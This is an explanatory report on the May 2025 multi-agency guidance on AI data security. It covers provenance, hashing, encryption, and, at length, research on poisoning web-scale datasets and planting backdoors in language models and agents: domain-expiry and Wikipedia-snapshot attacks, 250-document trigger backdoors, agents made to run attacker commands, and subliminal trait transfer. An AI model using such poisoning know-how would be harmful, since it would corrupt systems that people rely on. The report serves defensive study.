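# The joint guidance on AI data security from Five Eyes agencies (May 2025)

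## What the guidance is and what it asks for

On 22 May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), the United States' signals intelligence and code-making agency, released *AI Data Security* (2025), a 22-page information sheet on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Six government bodies from four countries wrote it: NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks; the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI); the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre; and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom. The guidance, which is voluntary, sets out ten general practices and then covers three areas of risk in more detail: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The Australian Cyber Security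 Centre (2025) and NCSC-NZ, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025), posted their own notices dated 23 May.

People commonly call the document Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The label is loose because no Canadian agency is a named author. It better fits *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the April 2024 guidance on which this one builds. The National Law Review used "Five Eyes" for the agencies behind that earlier document, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely* announced the centre's part in it. The centre also joined later related work, including *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

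The agencies wrote the guidance primarily for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. They name companies in the US defence industry, owners of national security systems, federal civilian agencies, and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. In its press release, NSA (2025) singled out system owners and administrators in the Department of Defense. The Australian Cyber Security Centre described a wider readership that includes organisations developing AI, which fits the contents better, since only a dataset publisher or model developer can carry out many of the measures.

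### The basic terms

Most current AI systems use machine learning. A program called a model adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. Anyone who can change those examples can change how the system behaves, which is why the data is a security matter.

A web-scale dataset is a training set of millions or billions of items from the public web. A curator assembles and publishes a dataset, and a data consumer builds or runs an AI system with data it did not produce. Many consumers never handle the original data because they start from a foundation model, which is a large general model that others adapt. Any fault in that model's training data can pass to any system built on it.

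Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Sometimes the aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might read road signs correctly until one has a certain sticker on it. Data drift is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data a deployed system receives, and it can happen without an attacker.

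Three tools recur throughout the guidance. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the code. A digital signature shows which key holder approved the file and that the file has not changed since.

The agencies define data security as the ability to protect data "from unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". They take this definition from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

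The same glossary defines data integrity in a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly, it is the degree to which people can trust data because of its origin, its history, the checks on its quality and its fit with the organisation's rules. In the narrow sense, which applies to data in transit, it is the degree to which someone can verify that no person or program changed the data unexpectedly. A spreadsheet of wrong measurements that is copied perfectly has integrity in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

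### Which risks arise at which stage

The agencies organize the risks by the six stages of the AI lifecycle in *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Stage | Main data security work | Supply chain | Maliciously modified data | Data drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan and design | Threat modelling, privacy by design | Yes | – | – |
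| 2. Collect and process data | Integrity, encryption, access controls, anonymisation | Yes | Yes | – |
| 3. Build and use model | Protection from tampering, secure training environment | Yes | Yes | – |
| 4. Verify and validate | Security testing, adversarial testing | Yes | Yes | – |
| 5. Deploy and use | Access controls, secure interfaces, anomaly monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Operate and monitor | Repeated risk assessment, incident planning, secure deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

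Supply chain risk is present from the planning stage, before the organisation holds any data. Drift becomes a risk only at deployment, because it concerns live inputs. The stages are less sequential than the table suggests, because the agencies want verification repeated each time new data or user feedback enters the model. They also want that material held to the same security standards as the original training data, so user ratings that a system learns from are part of its data supply chain.

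NIST is revising the framework because of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to a notice above the web copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In the plan, the White House told NIST, among other things, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those edits concerns the six stages.

### The ten practices

1. Source reliable data and track its provenance.
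2. Verify and maintain data integrity during storage and transport.
3. Use digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions.
4. Use trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data.
7. Store data securely.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques.
9. Delete data securely.
10. Assess data security risks continually.

Practices 1 to 3 rest on provenance records, hashes and signatures. Practices 4 to 10 are mostly established information security, applied to AI data.

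Trusted infrastructure (practice 4) combines a Zero Trust architecture with secure enclaves. Under Zero Trust, the system checks every access request, even from users and devices already inside the organisation's network. Secure enclaves are isolated areas of a computer that process sensitive data without exposing it to the rest of the machine.

Under Practice 5, organisations first sort their data by sensitivity so that they can apply the strictest controls where they need them. The practice also contains the only rule in the ten that is specific to AI outputs. In general, an output should have the same classification as the input data, rather than a separate set of guardrails. Suppose an analyst at a defence contractor asks an AI system to summarise information about a radar component, and the system draws on one restricted fault report and two hundred public articles. NSA and its partners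 do not explain how to classify an output from mixed inputs, but the cautious reading is that the whole summary should have the same classification as the restricted report.

Giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input means that nobody has to judge which sentences reveal sensitive information. That judgement is hard because a model can paraphrase a secret so thoroughly that a search for the original wording would miss it. However, the rule can lead to over-classification. Colleagues without clearance cannot read a summary of restricted material even if almost all of it is public knowledge, and if someone uses the summary in a later query, that output is restricted too. The rule can also restrict too little, because a summary of many public articles would be labelled public even if the articles together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The words "in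 general" leave room for exceptions, but the agencies do not say who may grant them.

Encryption (practice 6) should cover data in storage, in transit and during processing. The agencies recommend AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, which they regard as resistant to quantum computers. For data in transit they suggest TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, "with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption". Treating these as alternatives is a little too lenient, because the two ends of a TLS connection first have to agree on a key, and a future quantum computer could break the older methods of doing so, however strong the cipher.

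For storage (practice 7), the agencies call for devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption hardware and software. They describe Security Level 3 as robust, citing its definition in the older FIPS 140-2, but let each organisation choose its level. The changeover between the two standards has been slow. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list, though it still supports buying and using those modules for existing systems. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in active review under the new standard and 234 more in laboratory testing. Buyers who follow practice 7 strictly may therefore have a limited choice of products.

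The privacy techniques of practice 8 reduce what a leak would expose. Data masking replaces real names or numbers with realistic false ones while keeping the overall distribution of values. Federated learning trains a model across several local datasets and combines the results, so that the datasets themselves stay largely where they are; the agencies recommend adding secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Differential privacy adds random noise and gives a mathematical guarantee. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, a randomised procedure M, and any set S of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

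Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much including one person's record can raise the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1 the probability can rise by a factor of at most about 1.1, and at ε = 3 by at most about 20. A small budget makes it hard for an attacker to work out whether a given person was in the training data, but it requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. NIST warns that where data are sparse, this loss can also affect decisions about fairness. The agencies also acknowledge that some of these techniques may require too much computation to be practical.

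Under Practice 9, an organisation should overwrite a drive, erase its memory blocks, or destroy the key to its encrypted contents (cryptographic erase) before reusing or discarding it. The agencies refer readers to a 2014 NIST manual, which *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) has since replaced. NIST's announcement of the new edition describes a shift from hands-on instructions towards an organisation-wide programme. For techniques other than cryptographic erase, the new edition refers readers chiefly to the engineering standard IEEE 2883 and NSA's specifications. Wiping a drive does nothing to a model that has already learned from the data on it, a problem specific to AI that neither edition solves.

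For risk assessment (practice 10), the agencies point to NIST's AI framework and to its older framework for information systems in general. They cite the older one as "SP 800-3r2", but the correct number for *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) is SP 800-37 Revision 2. Near the end of the guidance, the agencies advise building a data management framework into AI systems from the start. For this they cite *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* by Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020), which is about a family of digital signatures and contains nothing on data management. Neither error changes the advice. A notice on the last page states that the authors used generative AI "carefully and responsibly" in developing the document and remain responsible for its accuracy. The notice does not identify the passages involved, and people also make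 citation errors without such tools, so there is no basis for attributing either error to the software.

### Faults that need no attacker

The agencies include three problems that can arise without malice under the heading of maliciously modified data. The first is missing metadata, the information that explains what a dataset contains and how it was collected, such as the units for a column of temperatures. The second is statistical bias, which pushes results consistently in one direction, unlike random error, which averages out. An insurer that trains a fraud detector mostly on city claims may systematically misjudge rural ones. NIST notes that such bias can occur "in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". The third is accidental duplication, which can lead a model to fit the repeated items too closely and do worse on new cases.

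The agencies define data security in terms of unauthorised acts, and none of these need involve one. ODNI treats completeness and uniqueness as dimensions of data quality and defines data security in a separate entry. NIST's framework likewise lists "secure and resilient" separately from "fair – with harmful bias managed", and describes highly secure but unfair systems as undesirable.

The breadth is still sensible, because the same checks find accidental errors and deliberate tampering before anyone knows which it is. A deduplication tool finds four thousand near-identical records whether a faulty export script or an intruder put them there, and a validation step finds a blank "source" field whether a clerk forgot it or an attacker deleted it. An organisation that looked only for attackers would miss accidental errors that also make data untrustworthy. Integrity is also hard to assign to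 quality or security alone, since ODNI counts it as a dimension of data quality but also includes it under data protection, of which data security is one component.

Only the controls that inspect the data's content address both tampering and bias. Hashes and signatures, the core of practices 2 and 3, detect unauthorised changes, so a biased dataset that nobody has altered will pass a hash check. The remedies differ even more. After an intrusion, the organisation has to close off access, find what else the intruder touched, and expect another attempt. An insurer whose data includes too few rural claims has to collect more of them.

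Some of the recommendations conflict. To counter poisoning, the agencies recommend software that removes statistically deviant records before training, but they also want training data to represent the whole subject, including unusual cases, to reduce bias. The software may treat three hundred rural claims among a hundred thousand as deviant, and deleting them would make the bias worse. The agencies also advise removing near-copies, yet suggest creating slight variations of good examples to outnumber poisoned ones. Provenance records can resolve this second conflict by showing which copies the organisation made on purpose, but they cannot show whether a rare record is false.

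The agencies give data drift its own chapter and say it is crucial to distinguish drift from an attack. They don't make the same distinction for bias, missing metadata or duplicates, where it would be just as useful. An organisation can sensibly run one set of content checks for all these faults, but it needs to find the cause before it deletes any data.

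## How to trace training data and check that it is unchanged

An organisation knows where its training data came from if it collected the data itself, for example by photographing its own equipment. If it trains on the public web, it depends on material that strangers published. Those strangers, or anyone who takes over their websites, may be able to change the material before the organisation downloads it. NSA and its partners divide web-scale datasets into three kinds, each with its own weakness.

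A curated dataset such as LAION-2B or COYO-700M lists web addresses of images with their captions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images. Curators share links instead of images because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive and redistributing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems. But the curator saw each image once, and a user may download it years later. If the website's domain registration has lapsed in the meantime, a new owner can put a different picture at the old address, an attack called split-view poisoning.

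Frontrunning poisoning targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages that the public can edit. Wikipedia is the main example. An attacker makes a malicious edit just before a snapshot, so that the snapshot captures it before volunteers remove it. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site within minutes, but they cannot remove it from a snapshot that already exists.

Web-crawled datasets are the least controlled. Common Crawl, for example, is a petabyte-sized archive of web pages that no curator has reviewed. There is no approved original to compare a page with, and no moderator to undo a bad change. The size of a change doesn't show whether it is malicious, because legitimate websites often rewrite whole pages.

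### The study behind the warnings

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could get bad data into a web-scale dataset at all, a question that earlier research had mostly skipped. The guidance takes its cost figures and its Wikipedia estimate from this study, which the researchers revised for a 2024 security conference.

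In 2022, the researchers checked which domains in ten image datasets had lapsed and were for sale, and they later priced them. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 40,000 or 75,000 images respectively. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already exposed on the day it was released, because its curators had spent nearly a year assembling it and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

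To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have affected. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled the chosen picture in 60% of the cases they tried.

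Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They calculated this from 18 months of edit history and the timing of past snapshots. The agencies write in the guidance that the analysis "demonstrated" this, but Carlini and colleagues expected limits on the rate of editing and bans on offending addresses to keep a real attacker well below that figure. The figure is better understood as the chance that a single well-timed edit survives until the snapshot, about one in fifteen. It is therefore a poor forecast of mass poisoning, but it is more worrying if an attacker targets a few particular articles and is prepared to try repeatedly. Using the same method, they calculated that 22 of 35 other language editions were easier to poison than the English one.

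The agencies also leave out that the researchers looked for real cases of the domain attack and found none. They searched for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, one domain clearly met both conditions, but its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found nothing in LAION-400M. The search covered only two datasets, and the LAION-400M comparison stopped in August 2022, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since. The agencies are justified in calling the attack a viable threat, but readers could easily conclude that it is common.

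The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. I can't say whether their reply counts for or against the guidance, but it explains why the main remedy is so ordinary.

### What dataset maintainers have changed

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of two Conceptual Captions datasets and four datasets from LAION, a non-profit research group, published SHA-256 hashes of their images. COYO-700M has only perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to a picture, but an attacker can get around them. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which came out after the first version of the study, had no hashes.

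Published hashes help only if someone checks them. About three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from one downloading program, and the researchers added a hash check to it. According to the program's documentation, PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the check is off by default, and the developers suggest it to users who "want to be extra safe". By default, the program computes a hash of each image it receives but doesn't compare it with the curator's, so it records the hash of a substituted image without detecting the change.

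Wikipedia's snapshots have also changed, apparently for unrelated reasons. The agencies describe them as twice-monthly, but they became monthly in January 2026, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. An attacker now has fewer chances to get a bad edit into a snapshot, but one that gets in stays in the newest copy for a month instead of at most 19 days. The database files still have a fixed date, the 1st of the month, according to a reply in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*.

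The foundation's engineers also built a new export system, which they said was for reliability. It provides SHA-256 hashes, which they chose over two older kinds in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A matching hash proves that a consumer has the file Wikimedia released, but that file may still contain vandalism. The engineers do not mention the two defences against frontrunning that the agencies recommend, a random copying order and a delay for review.

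### One image from collection to training

Suppose a rail operator is training a model to spot damaged bridges, and one of the training images is a photograph of a cracked support from a curated list. The table shows how the controls in practices 1 to 3 and the supply chain chapter apply to that photograph. H is the hash function, x is the file the curator saw, and x′ is the file the operator downloads.

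| Step | What happens | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The curator publishes H(x) with the link | Nothing yet, but it gives later checks a reference |
| Download | The operator checks whether H(x′) = H(x) | The operator has the file the curator saw |
| Signature | The operator signs the file on arrival | Which key approved the file, and that it has not changed since |
| Provenance record | The operator adds the source, date, hash and signature to an append-only record | Where the operator says the file came from, and when |
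| Cropping | An employee saves the crop as a new entry and signs it | Whose key approved the crop, and which original the entry names |
| Before training | The system checks the database | The training files match the record |
| Failed check | The system aborts the training run and staff audit the database | Something does not match, for a reason still to find |

The checks in the right-hand column don't test what the photograph shows. If the image was sound but its caption was wrong when the curator added the file, it will pass every check. The hash may not cover the caption, so the operator should sign the image and caption together.

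Unchanged data can still be unsound, as it was in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links. In December 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION's filters had missed them. LAION withdrew the dataset, compared it with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). An unaltered file behind any of those links would have passed a hash check. But the hashes were still useful, because LAION had computed them in 2023 in response to the poisoning study and could match them against the organisations' lists without opening any images.

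In a common design for the append-only record, each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so that hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁), and changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The agencies say that such a record helps ensure that no single party can manipulate the data undetected, but this is true only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent hash. Otherwise, an administrator who controls both the signing key and the only copy of the record could rewrite the whole chain. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs, which would also show whether a curator had given different lists to different customers.

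The agencies tell organisations to verify the database's "certificate" before training. A certificate usually means a document that ties a key to its owner, so verifying it alone would confirm whose key it is but would not detect an altered photograph. To detect one, the operator also has to recompute the hashes and verify the signatures on them.

All of these controls begin when a curator or consumer first handles the file, but content credentials can cover its earlier history. They are cryptographically protected metadata, attached to a picture or other media file, that can record its origin, its edits and the tools used to make it. For the bridge photograph, they might show which camera took it and that someone later adjusted the contrast. The agencies quote a caution that credentials alone cannot establish whether content is "true", since a genuine camera can photograph a staged scene.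 Credentials are also voluntary, so their absence does not indicate tampering.

### What the hash rule throws away

The agencies tell data consumers to discard any download that fails its hash check. This stops split-view poisoning almost completely, but it also discards a lot of usable data, because a hash changes even when a website resizes a picture or saves it in another format.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images the rule would discard from Conceptual Captions 3M, using original files from 2018 and a fresh download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The rule would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Most of these were probably harmless, since a search for attacks on the same dataset found only the domain with the advertisements, though nobody classified all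 1.8 million.

The loss is also unlikely to be random. When a website reprocesses its pictures, the dataset loses all of them at once, so the subjects the site specialised in become rarer in the training data. According to the researchers, LAION made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

The agencies advise curators to reduce the loss by periodically downloading their own lists and either removing changed images or flagging them for review. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each changed image would need 1,000 hours for Conceptual Captions 3M. The same work would take around 50 working years for LAION-400M, where the researchers found 175 million measurably different images within about five months of release.

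A looser rule would be to discard a changed image only if its domain has also changed hands, the pattern the researchers searched for. This would keep most of the resized pictures. It would also keep images altered by an intruder on somebody else's website or by an original owner with bad intentions. Ownership records are unreliable too. Two domains in the study looked as if new owners had bought them when the registration had only lapsed. I think this would be a reasonable trade for a model that recommends recipes, but not for one that inspects bridges.

 

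An organisation can avoid much of the problem by downloading a dataset soon after publication, checking it once and keeping its own signed copy.

### Snapshots and crawls

Hashes cannot stop frontrunning, in which an attacker makes a bad edit just before the curator takes a snapshot, because the edit is already in the snapshot when the curator computes the hash. The defence is to include an edit only after it has stayed up for a time d. If moderators need a time Δ to find and undo a bad edit, the attack fails when d is greater than Δ.

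Copying the pages in random order can increase d. Carlini and colleagues put the average detection time on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, an attacker who could not predict when a page would be copied would fail on about 90% of the articles (1 − 2.5/24). This assumes that the attacker does not repeat the edit from new accounts.

The other way is to wait before releasing the snapshot. The agencies call this "freezing edits", but in the researchers' more detailed version, the live site runs as usual while the curator holds back a copy and applies corrections from trusted moderators. The researchers estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot.

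Both methods depend on somebody noticing the edit. Averages don't show that some articles go unchecked for weeks, and small language editions have fewer moderators. A change that looks correct to a person but affects what a model learns could go unnoticed however long the delay.

For raw crawls, the agencies recommend relying on agreement between sites. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them. Agreement can be hard to judge, because fifty news sites that reprint the same wire photograph are really one source. The rule also favours popular material over rare material, which works against the agencies' own advice to make training data representative. A true photograph of an obscure bridge, for example, may appear only on one engineer's page. Developers also have to apply the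 rule before they remove duplicates, because the duplicates are the evidence of agreement.

The agencies accept that none of these measures is complete. If an organisation cannot do the necessary checks, they advise it not to use web-crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists. An organisation that starts from a foundation model cannot do those checks itself and has to rely on what the supplier tells it.

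### What a supplier can certify

The agencies say that data consumers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Limiting the certificate to known compromised data makes it a promise suppliers can keep, but it also lets a supplier sign truthfully without ever having looked for poisoned data.

The certificate is more useful if it states what the supplier compared the data with, and when. LAION's description of its cleaned dataset, for example, names the organisations that supplied the lists, says that the lists run to July 2024, and gives the number of matches. A buyer can therefore tell that the claim doesn't cover material discovered after that month. The agencies similarly say elsewhere in the guidance that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering and provide test results. Buyers would do well to ask for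 both in the certificate.

The agencies ask more of curators, who should certify, as far as they are able, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when it is published. No curator could establish that for billions of web pages, so at that scale the requirement depends almost entirely on how much the curator is able to check.

An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system, gives a buyer more to check. It is modelled on the component lists that software companies already supply. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing software format with fields for a hash of the model, the sources of its training data and the conditions of access to them. If investigators later find that a dataset was poisoned, a company with such lists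 can search them for the affected models instead of writing to every supplier.

The researchers tested their system on a cancer prediction model in a simulated secure research environment. They reported 98.7% fidelity when reproducing results and a 63% reduction in manual oversight. The test did not measure whether the system's records help anyone find poisoned data. Radanliev and colleagues also warn that attackers can forge an unsigned bill, so the bill needs a signature.

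The proposed format includes a hash of the model but only a description of the training data's source. This leaves another gap when the data came from a list of links. Two companies could both truthfully enter "LAION-400M" after downloading different images from the same addresses, and split-view poisoning exploits such differences. A useful entry would include a hash of the files the company used.

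Developers sign a model after training it. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes cryptographic attestation to protect models against tampering, among other threats. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, its signature will still be valid. Even with a signed model and a hashed dataset, the buyer cannot tell whether the developer trained the model on that dataset, unless someone trustworthy recorded and signed the training run as it happened.

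## Poisoned data, data drift and telling them apart

Hashes and signatures cannot detect poison planted before the curator first saw a file, so organisations also need defences that examine the data itself or limit the harm poison can do. NSA and its partners recommend several. Anomaly detection looks for statistically unusual records so that staff can remove them before training. Sanitisation cleans the data more broadly through filtering, sampling and normalisation (putting values on a common scale), and the agencies want it repeated before every training or fine-tuning run. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, in the hope that poison affects only a minority and the others outvote them. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them.

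### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

The agencies take this last idea from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. They state it in a few lines, but it depends on an assumption that they leave out. In full, the argument is:

1. How strongly a model learns a behaviour depends on the share of its training examples that teach it.
2. Adding clean examples, including slight variations of existing ones, reduces the poison's share.
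3. The poisoned examples are few, so an organisation can add enough clean ones to make that share negligible.
4. The model will therefore not learn the behaviour.

Step 3 is the agencies' proviso, and step 2 is arithmetic. Step 1 is the unstated assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested it five months after the guidance came out.

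Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the training sets had 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

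The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest training set and 0.0035% of the standard set for the smallest model. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model as 250 had on the smallest.

The agencies' condition is met here, since 250 documents is a small number, but their conclusion doesn't hold. This is probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't contradict what the model learned about it from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

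The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model. After 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from English to German in over 80% of triggered answers, whether the full set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found across 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share.

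### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing, which is harder. They counted a prompt as a success if the attack worked at least once in 32 tries. In single runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, reducing the poison from 0.1% of the training data to 0.0005% lowered success from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. Even 0.0005% was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. So 250 documents is not a universal threshold, and a more complicated behaviour may need far more poison. The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered, because the training set stayed the same size and both fell together.

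Clean data seems to counter poisoned data better when a model trains on it afterwards than when the two are mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned data at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 further clean examples reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. Further pretraining on clean data also weakened the language-switching backdoor, though slowly. The agencies say that outnumbering poisoned data with clean data works only during training and can't help an existing model. These results suggest almost the opposite, at least for an organisation that can train the model further.

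How much further training helps probably depends on whether it addresses the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues further trained their language-switching models on German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero in one model and below 30% in another. But a real defender wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. Hu and colleagues instead gave their agents ordinary instruction and safety training that did not target the backdoor. Their most effective attack had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of that training and 92.7% after the last.

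Dilution may still help against poison that does not rely on a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), poisoned fine-tuning data gave models a general fondness for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. Using 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples did matter here. Ordinary answers can counteract a general preference, but not a response to a phrase they never contain.

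General damage to a model's quality may also depend on the poisoned share of its training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, at different poisoned shares, ε. The results fitted Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, for instance, halving the share would cut the damage by about 65%. However, the models compared had equal token budgets, so a smaller share also meant fewer poisoned tokens, which makes the results weaker evidence for dilution than the formula suggests.

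Souly and colleagues' finding also matters for ensembles. Five models that share a poisoned foundation model may all respond to the same trigger, leaving no clean majority to outvote them. The models need different training data, and using different kinds of model isn't enough, since Draganov and colleagues' data affected models from several companies. If a developer divided a collection at random among five models, 250 poisoned documents would become about 50 per model, fewer than the 100 that failed to poison a model. Each model would also have only a fifth of the clean data, which is a serious loss for a large language model but may be acceptable for a small fraud detector.

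### How much filters catch

Detection rates vary widely with the attack. *RPP*, a 2026 paper on detecting poisoned samples, compares older detectors, including activation clustering, which groups training examples by the internal activity they produce in a model and looks for a suspicious group. In that comparison, activation clustering flagged 97.8% of the poisoned examples from one attack and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. Against another attack, it flagged 9.3% of the poisoned examples and 26.7% of the clean ones, so deleting 26.7% of the data at random would have removed more of the poison.

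If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, even an imperfect filter can be valuable. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' study, the largest training set would have about 155 million documents. A filter with the better of those two records would discard 4.3 million clean documents, which a developer could probably spare, and leave only five or six of the 250 poisoned ones. A filter that caught just 60% would leave 100. But an attacker who expected a filter could plant more, and the attacks in that comparison were designed for image classifiers, so the rates may not apply to text.

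*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) proposes a newer defence, which relies on models usually learning a backdoor more easily than ordinary material. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and selects the examples it predicts with the smallest errors, which are mostly poisoned. Training on these examples and unlearning the rest produces a strongly backdoored model. The defender uses this model only to identify poisoned examples, then removes them and trains the real model on what remains. The method should work less well on poison that is no easier to learn than the clean data.

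Draganov and colleagues designed their poison to look like ordinary short answers. They first tested their filters on older attacks, and an AI reviewer caught every poisoned example in several of them. On the new data, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the reviewer exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Rewording every answer with another model did not remove the poison's effect either. In most of these tests the whole dataset was poisoned, so the results apply more to a dishonest supplier than to a stranger who slips a few pages into a web crawl.

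### Traits that pass through unrelated data

That attack grew out of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed everything except numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the sequences. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families.

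Later studies have confirmed the effect but found it uneven. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it clearly in a Qwen model, less strongly in a Gemma model and hardly at all in a Ministral model. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

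Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model's parameters fixed. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters, and usually faded when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions another team that also found the effect only with LoRA, but took this as a clue to how the effect works, not as an artifact. In that paper's own tests, seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated transfers.

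Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it can still do harm, because LoRA is a common way to adapt a model and takes little compute. The effect also isn't limited to numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preferences from its faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. A content filter would find little to flag in such text. The paper suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it, so a provenance record for synthetic data should include that model and its instructions as well as the company that supplied the file.

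### What causes data drift and how to measure it

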